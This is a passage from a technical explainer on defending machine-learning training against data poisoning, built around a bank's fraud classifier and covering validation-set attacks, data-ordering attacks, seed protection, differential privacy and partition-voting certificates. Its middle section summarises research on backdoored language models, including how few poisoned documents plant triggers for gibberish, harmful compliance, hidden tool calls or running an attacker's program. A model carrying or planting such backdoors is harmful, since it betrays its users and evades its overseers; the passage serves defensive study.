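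The attacker's 500 payments would pass, both because one planted payment barely changes a classifier and because few of the bank's trusted records concern this merchant. The bank could instead test all of a merchant's new records together and measure the effect on that merchant's known frauds. Together, the 500 payments would lower the scores of those frauds to the 4% in the earlier example, a drop the bank would easily notice. This test requires known frauds at the merchant, and it would also reject honest records if the merchant's business had changed.

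Testing groups also takes less computing time. With 100,000 new payments a month and five repetitions, the original method trains 500,000 extra models. At one second each, that takes one processor nearly six days, and a large model takes far longer than a second to train. If the payments come from 10,000 merchants, testing by merchant takes 50,000 runs, or about 14 hours. A team that lacks a trusted set or enough computing time can instead use defences that change the training algorithm, which need no clean validation data according to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022).

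### When the attacker reaches the validation set

An attacker with write access to the validation set can decide which candidate model is chosen, and this may take very few records because good candidates usually have similar scores. Suppose the training set is already poisoned and the bank is choosing between two models. One is a simple model that blends the merchant with its neighbours and has not learned the backdoor. It catches 900 of the 1,000 frauds in the validation set. The other is more flexible, has learned the backdoor and catches 895. The attacker adds six records labelled "fraud" that the flexible model catches and the simple one misses. The flexible model now leads by 901 to 900, so the bank releases the model with the backdoor, even though the attacker's records make up only 0.006% of the validation set.

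The usual solution is a separate test set controlled by different people. The bank's audit department, for example, could keep one in its own account, with records from a different source and labels from different investigators. It would test the developers' chosen model on this set once and tell them only whether the model passed. If both sets come from the same supplier or pass through the same preparation script, an attacker can still corrupt them together, as discussed earlier.

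AWS expects a model's test results to be similar to its results on the other sets, so a large gap is a warning. With 1,000 frauds in each set, the standard error of the difference between two recalls of about 90% is 1.3 points. The comparison would probably catch an attacker who inflated the validation score by four points, but it would not catch the six added records, because the two finalists differ by only half a point. The separate test set limits how bad a model the attacker can get approved, but it does not guarantee that the better finalist won. The audit department should therefore run both finalists and compare their results at each merchant. A model that misses every known fraud at one merchant will stand out there even if its average is good.

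The department that holds the test set might be dishonest. McGraw and colleagues list the risk that someone arranges evaluation data to make a model look good, and they suggest this is much harder when the data and results are public. A bank cannot publish its customers' payments, and an attacker could see from a public test set which merchants it covers. The bank can instead publish the Merkle root of the test set before training begins, and later let an outside auditor check the records against the root and repeat the test.

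## Randomizing the records, their order and the training steps

Even if the bank separates its stores well, some poisoned records may pass the quarantine and reach the training snapshot. The bank can still randomize the training run itself. It can choose at random which records to use, process them in a random order, and add random noise to the parameter updates. (Taking snapshots at random times, as discussed for Wikipedia, and training several models on random subsets, the subject of the next section, are related measures.)

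### Selecting records at random

If the bank trains on a random 10% of its million records, about 50 of the attacker's 500 records will be selected, but they will still make up about 0.05% of the training data. The fraud proportion at the attacker's merchant will also stay at about 4%, because only about two of the 20 genuine frauds there will be selected.

Training on a random fraction s of the bank's data helps if the attack requires a fixed number of poisoned records, N, because the attacker then has to plant N / s. If the attack instead requires poisoned records to make up a fixed share of the training data, random selection doesn't help, and the bank would do better to collect more clean data.

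| The bank's choice | Attack that needs a fixed number | Attack that needs a fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a random 10% of the records | The attacker must plant ten times as many | No change |
| Collect ten times as much clean data | No change | The attacker must plant about ten times as many |

Early studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On this assumption, the largest models looked hard to poison.

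### The experiment with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the data sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set at random positions and repeated every combination with three seeds, which made 72 models.

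The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a short trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

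The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model on its standard data set. The attack worked about equally well despite this more than 20-fold difference.

Souly and colleagues then tested whether the poison's placement mattered. They continued training a half-trained Pythia model, adding poisoned samples to teach it a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. They poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth, and poisoned samples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each affected batch. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had processed. Densely poisoned batches were somewhat less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. The attack worked at about the same speed whether it began after 35,000, 71,000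 or 142,000 batches of clean training.

The pattern held in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch languages in over 80% of tests after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. For Llama 3.1, which the researchers trained to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, they fitted a formula for the success rate with m poisoned examples among n:

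success = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^m)

By this formula, an attack needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach 80% success when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit their results as well.

These results fit the explanation Hillel and colleagues suggested for poisoned ratings, that most clean data concerns other subjects and does nothing to cancel the poison. The extra clean text in the pretraining runs did not contain the trigger. In the Llama tests, the researchers varied the number of harmless instructions but always included as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples. The proportion of poisoned records can still matter when it is measured only among records that contain the trigger. For example, adding twenty genuine frauds at the attacker's merchant would help the bank more than adding a million payments at other merchants.

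### How far the number generalizes

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not show that this behaviour survives the training that turns a language model into a product. They imitated that training by fine-tuning the models on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples reduced the success of the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor to below 30%, and the Pythia backdoor almost disappeared.

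Later work supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but finds very different thresholds. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) trained models to answer "Sure" when a trigger accompanied a harmful request. The open models often then complied with the request, but GPT-3.5-turbo stopped after the one word. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that made a model secretly call a software tool. Its 161 training runs varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even though 750 would have been almost half of the smallest data set. Clean data still helped to hide the backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model called the tool even without the trigger, which made the backdoor easy to catch.

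*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes a harder task, in which the trigger makes a model that operates a computer download and run the attacker's program. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text, or about 500,000 documents, made the model produce the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. Poisoning 2,500 documents did so on 1.4% of prompts. This backdoor survived three later stages of clean training. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, poisoning 0.1% of the text worked on 93% of prompts.

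| Source | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result | Amount of clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at every model size | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Switch to German | 50–90 | Over 80% success | About 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
| *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuning | Answer "Sure" | About 50 | Nearly 100% success | About 1,000 to 10,000 examples |
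| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Hidden tool call | About 1,000 | Often installed | 795 to 3,181 examples |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Run the attacker's program | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts | 100 billion tokens, not varied |

The last row suggests that an attacker needs more documents for a complicated behaviour than for gibberish. It does not help decide between count and share, because both changed together.

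For sabotage, the poisoned share of the data probably matters more. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as that share, x, grew. The damage approximately followed c · x^a, where c and a are constants fitted to the results. In a smooth model of training, a would be 2, because the parameters shift in proportion to x and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of the shift. The measured exponents, however, were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. If the damage depends on the share, adding clean data should reduce the damage, but discarding data at random should not.

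Random selection is therefore most useful to a developer who has to leave out some web text anyway because computing time is limited. If the developer secretly selects a random 10% of the available documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the training set has to get about 2,500 into the pool. The bank gains little and risks losing its evidence of fraud, because the chance that a random 10% of its records contains none of the 20 genuine frauds is 0.9²⁰, or 12%.

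The bank could keep every fraud and sample only the payments labelled "legitimate", which would raise the merchant's fraud proportion to 20 / (20 + 50), or 29%. But this would raise fraud scores at all merchants, so the bank would have to raise its blocking threshold, which would remove most of the apparent protection.

### Why the order of the records matters

Most large models learn by stochastic gradient descent, the small-batch method introduced in the first section. After each batch, the program moves the parameters θ a small step in the direction that reduces the batch's loss:

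θ_new = θ − η · ∇L_batch(θ)

Here ∇L_batch is the gradient, the direction in which the batch's loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. One pass through all the batches is an epoch. If the program draws batches at random, their gradients on average match the gradient for the full data set, but they may not if someone else chooses the batches.

The order of the records matters because each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced. Suppose a model's only parameter is its estimate of the probability that a payment to one merchant is fraudulent, and each record moves the estimate halfway towards its label, 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate. Starting from 0.5, a legitimate payment followed by a fraudulent one moves the estimate to 0.25 and then 0.625. The same records in the opposite order move it to 0.75 and then 0.375. Real learning rates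 are much smaller, so swapping two records has almost no effect, but an attacker who arranges every batch can accumulate many small effects.

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) harmed models by reordering their training data, without changing any records. Their attacker cannot see the model but controls something between the data store and the model, such as the disk, the operating system or the code that draws batches. During the first epoch, the attacker copies the batches and trains a smaller model on them. After that, the attacker ranks the data by the smaller model's loss and rearranges it, for example from lowest loss to highest.

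The table gives accuracy on test data for two collections of photographs and one of news articles. The ranges cover four ways of arranging the data.

| Data set | Random order | Whole batches reordered | Records regrouped into new batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
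| AG News (articles) | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

The scores for regrouped photographs overstate the attacked models' accuracy, because the models reached them in the first epoch, before the rearranging began. In later epochs their accuracy was little better than chance. Even one attacked epoch could do lasting damage. In one test, the researchers reordered the batches only in the tenth epoch, and the model was still three percentage points less accurate at the hundredth. Reordering whole batches was much less effective in runs that resampled the batches every epoch, lowering accuracy on the photographs by at most about three points. Resampling did not stop an attacker who could regroup individual records.

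A bank would probably notice such a loss of accuracy on its trusted set, but it would be less likely to notice the backdoor that Shumailov and colleagues planted with clean photographs. They calculated the gradient that poisoned images would produce, then searched for batches of clean images with a similar gradient. With access to the model, the best version of the attack made the model give the attacker's answer on 91% of images with the trigger, and accuracy on clean images fell by only about one point. Without that access, success was lower and varied widely. A different trigger, made of nine white lines, worked poorly even with access. The attacker also has to repeat some records and omit others, not just reorder them, so a program that checks whether every record appears exactly once per epoch would detect the attack.

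Ordinary shuffling prevents an attacker from benefiting from a chosen order, but it leaves the poisoned records in the training set and is not a proven defence against data poisoning. It can even help the attacker by spreading the poison through the data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, attacks worked best when the poison was spread evenly. Poison at the beginning was mostly ineffective, because later clean training removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked if there were about 100 examples or more and the learning rate stayed constant, but failed if the learning rate fell towards zero. The bank should still shuffle, because otherwise someone who controls when records arrive may also control their place in the training order.

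### Choosing, protecting and recording the seed

Shumailov and colleagues compare stochastic gradient descent to cryptography, because both depend on randomness, and recommend that developers be able to show where that randomness came from. They do not describe a procedure for this, but the bank can adapt one from ordinary cryptographic practice. Such a procedure only stops people from manipulating the random choices and does not remove poisoned data.

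Nobody who writes the training code or supplies data should choose the seed, because they could try many seeds and keep one that gives the result they want. If the bank trains on a random 10% of its records, about one seed in eight excludes all 20 of the merchant's genuine frauds. A dishonest engineer could find such a seed in minutes by running the selection without training any models.

The bank can have its signing service calculate the seed after it has frozen the snapshot and signed the manifest:

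seed = HMAC(K, root ‖ run number)

K is a secret key, separate from the one that splits customers, and the root is the Merkle root of the snapshot. Before the freeze, an attacker who could predict the seed could adjust the planted records until the selection or order suited them. With this formula, changing any record changes the seed, and nobody can calculate the new seed without K. After the freeze, an attacker who learns the seed can no longer adjust the records to suit it. The service should still give the seed only to the training job until the run ends, so that nobody handling the data in transit can use the seed.

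The service should also issue each run number only once and record it even if the developers discard the model. Otherwise they could request new seeds until one produced the result they wanted.

To repeat a run, an auditor needs the seed, the run number, the snapshot's root, the training settings, and the exact versions of the code and its libraries. The result may differ slightly, because parallel processors do not always add numbers in the same order. The auditor can check the order of the records more exactly. As the training program processes each batch, it adds the record identifiers to a running hash and sends the hash to a log outside the training account. The auditor recalculates the order from the seed, hashes it the same way, and compares the result with the log. This works only if the program also checks each record against the manifest, because a compromised disk could otherwise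 return a different record from the one requested.

The random number generator needs the same protection as the seed. NIST warns that an attacker could replace the generator, and the replacement can produce an order of the attacker's choosing even if the seed has not been tampered with. The auditor should repeat the calculation on another machine with a separately obtained copy of the generator. The generator should also be cryptographic, because with many ordinary generators, an observer who sees enough of the output can predict the rest.

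### Adding noise to the training steps

The original purpose of differential privacy was to stop people from learning about an individual from a trained model, but its limit on the influence of any one record also applies to a poisoned record. In the usual method for large models, the program changes each training step as follows:

1. It calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each record in the batch.
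2. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C, which is known as clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C.
4. It divides by the batch size B and updates the parameters with the result.

In symbols, the step uses

g = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient. Without clipping, one record with a wildly wrong label can move the parameters much further than a typical record. Clipping prevents this, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether any single record was present. But many poisoned records that push in the same direction can still add up to a large effect.

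The strength of the guarantee depends on a number ε, with smaller values meaning stronger protection. For any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models, the strict form requires

P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(model from D′ is in S)

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derived from this how much an attacker can achieve with m poisoned records. Let J be the attacker's expected cost, a non-negative measure of how far the trained model is from what they want. Changing one record can reduce J to no less than e^(−ε) of its previous value, so changing m records gives

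J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−mε) · J(clean)

For the bank, the cost could be 1 if the trained classifier blocks the attacker's payments and 0 if it lets them through. J is then the probability that training produces a classifier that blocks them. If that probability is 95% with clean data, the table shows the lowest the attacker could make it.

| ε | 1 poisoned record | 21 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
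| 0.01 | 94% | 77% | 58% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 12% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 1 | 35% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned records. At ε = 0.1, it allows seven poisoned records to halve the bank's chances, and it is worthless against the attacker's 500.

These figures are lower limits, and actual attacks may achieve less. Ma and colleagues found a gap between the bound and the best attacks they could devise. In one experiment with ε = 1, they altered 100 of 1,598 wine records to make a model overrate a poor wine. Under the bound, altering only five records could have cut the attacker's cost by 99%. Part of the gap may exist because the attacks were weak, so the bank should not rely on it.

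Ma and colleagues added noise to the training objective or to the finished parameters. Their bound also covers other methods that meet the strict definition, but clipping and adding noise at each step usually meets only a looser one, which adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, the bank's guaranteed minimum falls to zero at about 116 poisoned records. Under either definition, the guarantee assumes that the attacker does not know the noise values in advance, so their seed must be secret too. If the bank also relies on differential privacy to protect its customers, the seed must stay secret after training, because anyone who has it may be able to subtract the noise.

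Accuracy falls partly because of the noise and partly because the limit on the influence of poisoned records applies equally to honest ones. At ε = 0.01, the merchant's 20 genuine frauds can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.2, or 1.22. If a classifier trained without them would have a 10% chance of blocking such payments, adding them raises that chance to at most about 12%. The classifier can therefore reach the table's 95% at this setting only if it learns the pattern from frauds at other merchants.

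A bank considering differential privacy should train classifiers at several values of ε and compare their recall on the trusted set, including recall at small merchants, where it is likely to fall most. A moderate ε works better with the caps on contributors described earlier. The caps reduce m, so the bank doesn't need an ε so small that the classifier stops learning from rare frauds.

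## Training many models on separate parts of the data and voting

Differential privacy limits each record's effect on a single model. A team can instead split the training set among many models and have them vote, so that each record affects only a limited number of models. The team can then use the votes to calculate a prediction's certified radius, which is the largest number of poisoned records for which the prediction is guaranteed not to change.

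The ten models in the earlier example are too few to defend against the fraud attack. The number of parts has to be large compared with the number of poisoned records, and each part still has to contain enough data to train a model.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved a guarantee of this kind against attackers who can insert or delete any records they like. A bank with 100 models would apply their method as follows:

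1. It assigns each training record to one of 100 partitions with a hash, for example HMAC(K, payment number) mod 100. This is the construction that split the customers earlier, with a different key.
2. It trains one model on each partition, using no records from the others.
3. It runs all 100 models on each new payment and counts how many predict each class.
4. It accepts the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

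The hash must use only the record's own contents. If the bank assigned records to partitions in order of arrival, an attacker could insert one record near the beginning, shift every later record into a different partition and change all 100 models.

Suppose the classifier can answer "fraud", "legitimate" or "refer to an investigator", and a payment receives 62 votes for fraud, 25 for legitimate and 13 for referral. One planted record changes one partition and therefore at most one vote. The most damage it can do is to move a vote from "fraud" to "legitimate", which narrows the gap by two. After 18 such changes the count is 44 to 43 and the bank still blocks the payment. After 19 it is 43 to 44. The certified radius is therefore 18. In general, if the winning class c has n_c votes,

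radius = ⌊(n_c − max (n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋

The maximum is over all other classes c′, and the brackets mean rounding down. The term t_c′ is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c, and 0 otherwise. The tie-break affects the radius only when the gap in votes is even. With 62 votes to 26, 18 changes produce a tie at 44, so the radius is 18 if "fraud" comes first in the list and 17 if it doesn't. Even a unanimous vote of 100 models has a radius of at most 50.

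The proof assumes that a single poisoned record gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on it, so it holds for any type of model. It doesn't require the assignment of records to partitions to be secret, because the radius already allows for an attacker who puts every record in a different partition. A secret key is still worthwhile because, without one, an attacker who in practice needs several records per model could concentrate them on 51 of the 100 models.

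Inserting or deleting a record counts as one change. Altering a record counts as two, because the new version may belong in a different partition, in which case one model loses a record and another gains one. The vote of 62 to 25 therefore withstands 18 insertions but only nine alterations. If the hash ignores the label, flipping a label affects only one partition and counts as one change.

### Shared steps that break the guarantee

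The guarantee fails if the models share anything that a poisoned record can influence. In the previous section, for example, the bank calculated the random seed from the Merkle root of the whole snapshot, so one planted record would change the root, the seed and possibly all 100 models. Each model needs its own seed, calculated from the root of its own partition. Levine and Feizi use the partition's number as the seed, and they sort each partition before training so that the order of arrival has no effect.

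Data preparation can also link the partitions. If each payment's description includes the merchant's average payment, one planted payment changes that average in all the merchant's records, whichever partition they are in. Levine and Feizi borrowed a method that had a small error of this kind, which they corrected: it scaled the images in every subset by constants calculated from the entire training set. The bank could calculate such averages within each partition or take them from a trusted set. It should also use the trusted set to choose the blocking threshold, since all the models share that threshold.

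*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks, where records depend on one another. The extension requires that changing one record does not move another to a different partition. It assigns each link to a partition by hashing the features of the two points the link joins. This is safe if the attacker can change links and labels but not features.

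### Random, overlapping subsets

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a similar guarantee for bagging, an older method that trains each model on a random draw from the training set. The draws overlap, so one record can reach several models. But if the draws are small enough, most of them contain no poison. When m of n records are poisoned, the probability that a draw of s records is clean is

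(1 − m/n)^s

The fraud attacker has about 400 of the 800,000 records in the training set. A random draw of 1,000 records contains none of the attacker's about 61% of the time, and a draw of 8,000 only about 2% of the time.

Let g be the gap between the share of models that predict the winning class and the share that predict the runner-up. Against an attacker who alters existing records, the certified radius is

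radius = ⌈n · (1 − (1 − g/2)^(1/s)) − 1⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. As in Deep Partition Aggregation, the prediction is safe as long as the share of models that poison could reach is less than half the gap. Jia and colleagues derive separate formulas for insertion and deletion. The table applies all three to a vote of 90% to 10%.

| Records per draw | Alterations | Insertions | Deletions |
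|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 408 | 470 | 1,286 |
| 8,000 | 51 | 58 | 160 |

Deletion is the weakest attack because it only reduces the amount of clean data.

These figures assume that the bank knows the exact shares, which would require a model for every possible draw. In practice it trains perhaps 1,000 models and estimates the shares, with a margin for error. If 900 of the 1,000 predict fraud, the bank can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least about 86%, and the first figure in the table falls from 408 to about 360. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, there was at most a 0.1% chance that any radius in the whole test set was too large. Deep Partition Aggregation has no such uncertainty. Otherwise the two methods differ little when the draws are small. Levine and Feizi calculated that 200 flipped labels among 60,000 would reach 15.4% of models trained on random draws of 50 labels,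 and at most 16.7% of models trained on partitions of 50.

A bank that already uses bagging probably doesn't have this protection. Ordinary bagging, including the usual form of random forest, trains each model on a random sample as large as the full training set, drawn with repeats. Each record therefore reaches about 63% of the models, and every model in the bank's ensemble would learn from planted payments. An auditor should ask how many records each model receives as well as how many models there are.

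### Certified accuracy and its cost

Levine and Feizi tested their method on handwritten digits (MNIST), the CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs (GTSRB). Certified accuracy at a given number of poisoned records is the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly with a radius of at least that number. The median radius in the table is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%. The training times are totals for one graphics processor.

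| Collection and training images | Partitions | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5 hours |
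| GTSRB, 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

The MNIST result of 509 records, or 0.85% of the training set, is impressive, but handwritten digits are easy to learn from a few examples. On CIFAR-10 the best median radius was nine records, or 0.018% of the training set. Using more partitions raises the largest possible radius but leaves each model with less data, and on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB the loss of data outweighed the gain. With 1,000 partitions, CIFAR-10 had no median radius because the vote was wrong on more than half the images even without an attack.

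The method reduces accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 ensemble reached 70.2%, whereas the single network in Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, which had a different design, reached 90.5%. Training requires less computation than the number of models suggests, because each record trains only one model, and the models can train in parallel. Prediction adds more computation, because every model must run each time. This is practical for a small fraud classifier but not for most large ones.

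In Jia and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, an ensemble of 1,000 models, each trained on 100 images, had a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 poisoned records. On a simpler task, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, bagging certified 96.95% of images against 50 poisoned records, while the differential-privacy method of Ma and colleagues and a method based on adding noise to the data certified none. Results on CIFAR-10 improved greatly when the models used features from a network that somebody else had trained, but the guarantee then assumes that nobody poisoned that network.

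An attacker who can change only labels, such as an employee of a labelling firm, is much easier to resist. Every model can learn general features from all the inputs and use only the labels in its own partition. With 1,000 partitions, this version of Levine and Feizi's method classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a median radius of 392 flipped labels.

### Splitting the bank's training set

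The table compares several ways of splitting the bank's 800,000 training records, 8,000 of them fraud. For each, it gives the largest radius against insertions that the vote could achieve if the models agreed almost perfectly. It assumes that the 400 planted records fall at random. The bagging rows assume 1,000 models and 99.9% confidence.

| Arrangement | Records per model | Frauds per model | Models that receive poison | Largest possible radius |
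|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 partitions | 80,000 | 800 | 10 of 10 | 5 |
| 100 partitions | 8,000 | 80 | about 98 of 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 partitions | 800 | 8 | about 330 of 1,000 | 500 |
| Bagging, draws of 8,000 | 8,000 | 80 | about 980 of 1,000 | about 68 |
| Bagging, draws of 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | about 390 of 1,000 | about 550 |

A hundred partitions would help against the smaller attacks described earlier. The attack with 21 planted records can't overturn a vote of 72 to 28, and the one with eleven flipped labels can't overturn a vote of 62 to 38. But the bank may not get majorities that large even before an attack. The training set contains about 16 of the merchant's 20 genuine frauds, spread over about 15 partitions. The other 85 or so models are trained on no frauds at this merchant and can recognise one only by its resemblance to fraud elsewhere.

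With 100 partitions, the radius cannot exceed 50, so there is no guarantee against 400 planted records. A thousand partitions could be enough, but only if about 900 of the models agreed on "fraud" before the attack. That is unlikely, because each model learns from only 800 payments, of which about eight are fraud. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that models trained on small draws tend to predict whichever class is most common in their draw. For the bank, this would nearly always be "legitimate". Giving the rarer class more weight in training reduces this bias, but each model would still have only about eight examples of fraud to learn from.

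Chen and colleagues also propose giving every model all the records known to be clean and splitting only the suspect ones. This suits the bank, because the fraud attacker plants only records labelled "legitimate". If investigators have confirmed all 8,000 frauds, each of the 1,000 models can learn from all of them, plus its own share of about 792 legitimate payments. About 670 models would receive no planted record. If these recognise the fraud and the other 330 do not, the bank blocks the payment. However, the radius of that vote is only about 170, so the bank could not prove that the 400 planted records had no effect on the result.

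This arrangement has several drawbacks. Confirming 8,000 frauds would take one investigator about ten months. The models process eleven times as many records in training, and the bank has to correct their scores for the artificially high share of fraud. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who removes genuine frauds from the shared set, since all the models learn from it. Chen and colleagues tested a related arrangement on MNIST, in which the attacker could poison only images of the digit 9. Their arrangement had a higher certified accuracy than ordinary bagging at every number of poisoned records.

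The bank could also hash the merchant code instead of the payment number. All 400 planted records would then land in the same partition and corrupt one vote in 100. Levine and Feizi's proof still applies, because it depends only on how many partitions change, so the radius now counts merchants instead of payments. The other 99 models are trained without this merchant's records, so they classify its payments by the remaining fields. The drawback is that only one model learns from each merchant's history of fraud. A dishonest supplier who can invent payments at any merchant could still reach every partition. For an attack through a single merchant account, this is probably the best way to split the data, although the support for it comes from the proof and not from an experiment with payments.

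### Closer bounds

A certified radius can be smaller than the number of poisoned records that an ensemble actually withstands, so researchers have tried to calculate tighter bounds or make better use of the same votes. Chen and colleagues' framework enlarges the radius very slightly by removing two rounding terms from Jia and colleagues' formula. It also covers different ways of drawing records, but the choice of method hardly matters. On the digits 1 and 7, with draws of ten images, certified accuracy fell to zero at 855, 857 or 868 poisoned records, depending on the method.

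Certified accuracy is normally calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of poisoned records for every test input, but a real attacker has to use one poisoned training set for all of them. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many predictions a single attack could change. The table shows the results for Bank, a two-class tabular dataset with 35,211 training records, using 20 models and 10,000 test records. The figures give the predictions that are certain to stay the same, whether or not they are correct.

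| Insertions or deletions | Ordinary random draws, one attack on all | Hashed partitions, each prediction attacked separately | Hashed partitions, one attack on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,449 | 9,599 | 9,718 |
| 2 | 0 | 9,009 | 9,209 |
| 3 | 0 | 7,076 | 7,270 |
| 4 | 0 | 5,778 | 5,968 |
| 5 | 0 | 4,686 | 4,930 |

Considering one attack on all the predictions improves the guarantee only modestly, while replacing the random draws with a hash improves it far more. Each draw contained about 5% of the records, so the average record was in one of the 20 draws, but by chance about ten records would be in six. By altering two such records, an attacker can affect more than half the models. Jia and colleagues' certificate avoids this by averaging over all possible draws, but here the attacker knows the draws and can choose which records to alter. The bank should therefore use a hash, or at least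 fix the training snapshot before it makes the draws.

Even the hashed version guaranteed fewer than half of the predictions against five poisoned records. This data set resembles the bank's payments more than photographs do, so the result is a reason not to judge the method by MNIST.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the training set into smaller pieces and trains each model on several of them, in a fixed pattern that limits how many models any record can affect. Compared with Deep Partition Aggregation, this raised the share of certified test images by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB.

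*Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes. In the example with 62, 25 and 13 votes, suppose ten of the 13 models that chose referral rank "fraud" above "legitimate". "Fraud" then wins the second round 72 to 28, and the radius can rise from 18 to about 22. The proof must also rule out an attack that eliminates the winner in the first round, which requires two other classes to overtake it. A classifier with only two classes gains nothing, because the second round would repeat the first.

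All these methods assume that one poisoned record is enough to control a model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops this assumption for flipped labels by analysing the inside of each model to determine how many flips it can withstand. If an attacker needed four flipped labels instead of one to change each vote, overturning the vote of 62 to 25 would take 19 × 4 = 76 flips, and the radius would rise from 18 to 75.

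### What a certificate says about a trigger

A certificate applies to one exact input. If a clean picture of a stop sign has a radius of 18, that radius doesn't apply to a picture of the same sign with a sticker on it, which is a different input with its own vote. An ensemble can therefore have high certified accuracy on an ordinary test set and still have a backdoor.

The bank can avoid this problem by calculating a radius for each live payment. The payment already contains the merchant code, so the calculation includes the trigger. If the radius is 18 and the attacker planted no more than 18 records, the ensemble gives the answer it would have given without them. That answer may still be wrong, because a certificate guarantees only that the poison did not change it. A large radius also does not show that the data is clean. If the 98 poisoned models in the 100-partition ensemble all let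 the payment through, the vote of 98 to 2 has a radius of nearly 50, but the attacker planted 400 records, so the guarantee does not apply.

A car maker can't calculate how its models would vote on an image containing a sticker it has never seen. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses this problem with certificates that cover changes to the training data and the test input together. The training methods it analyses combine small random batches, noise, differential privacy and partitioning.

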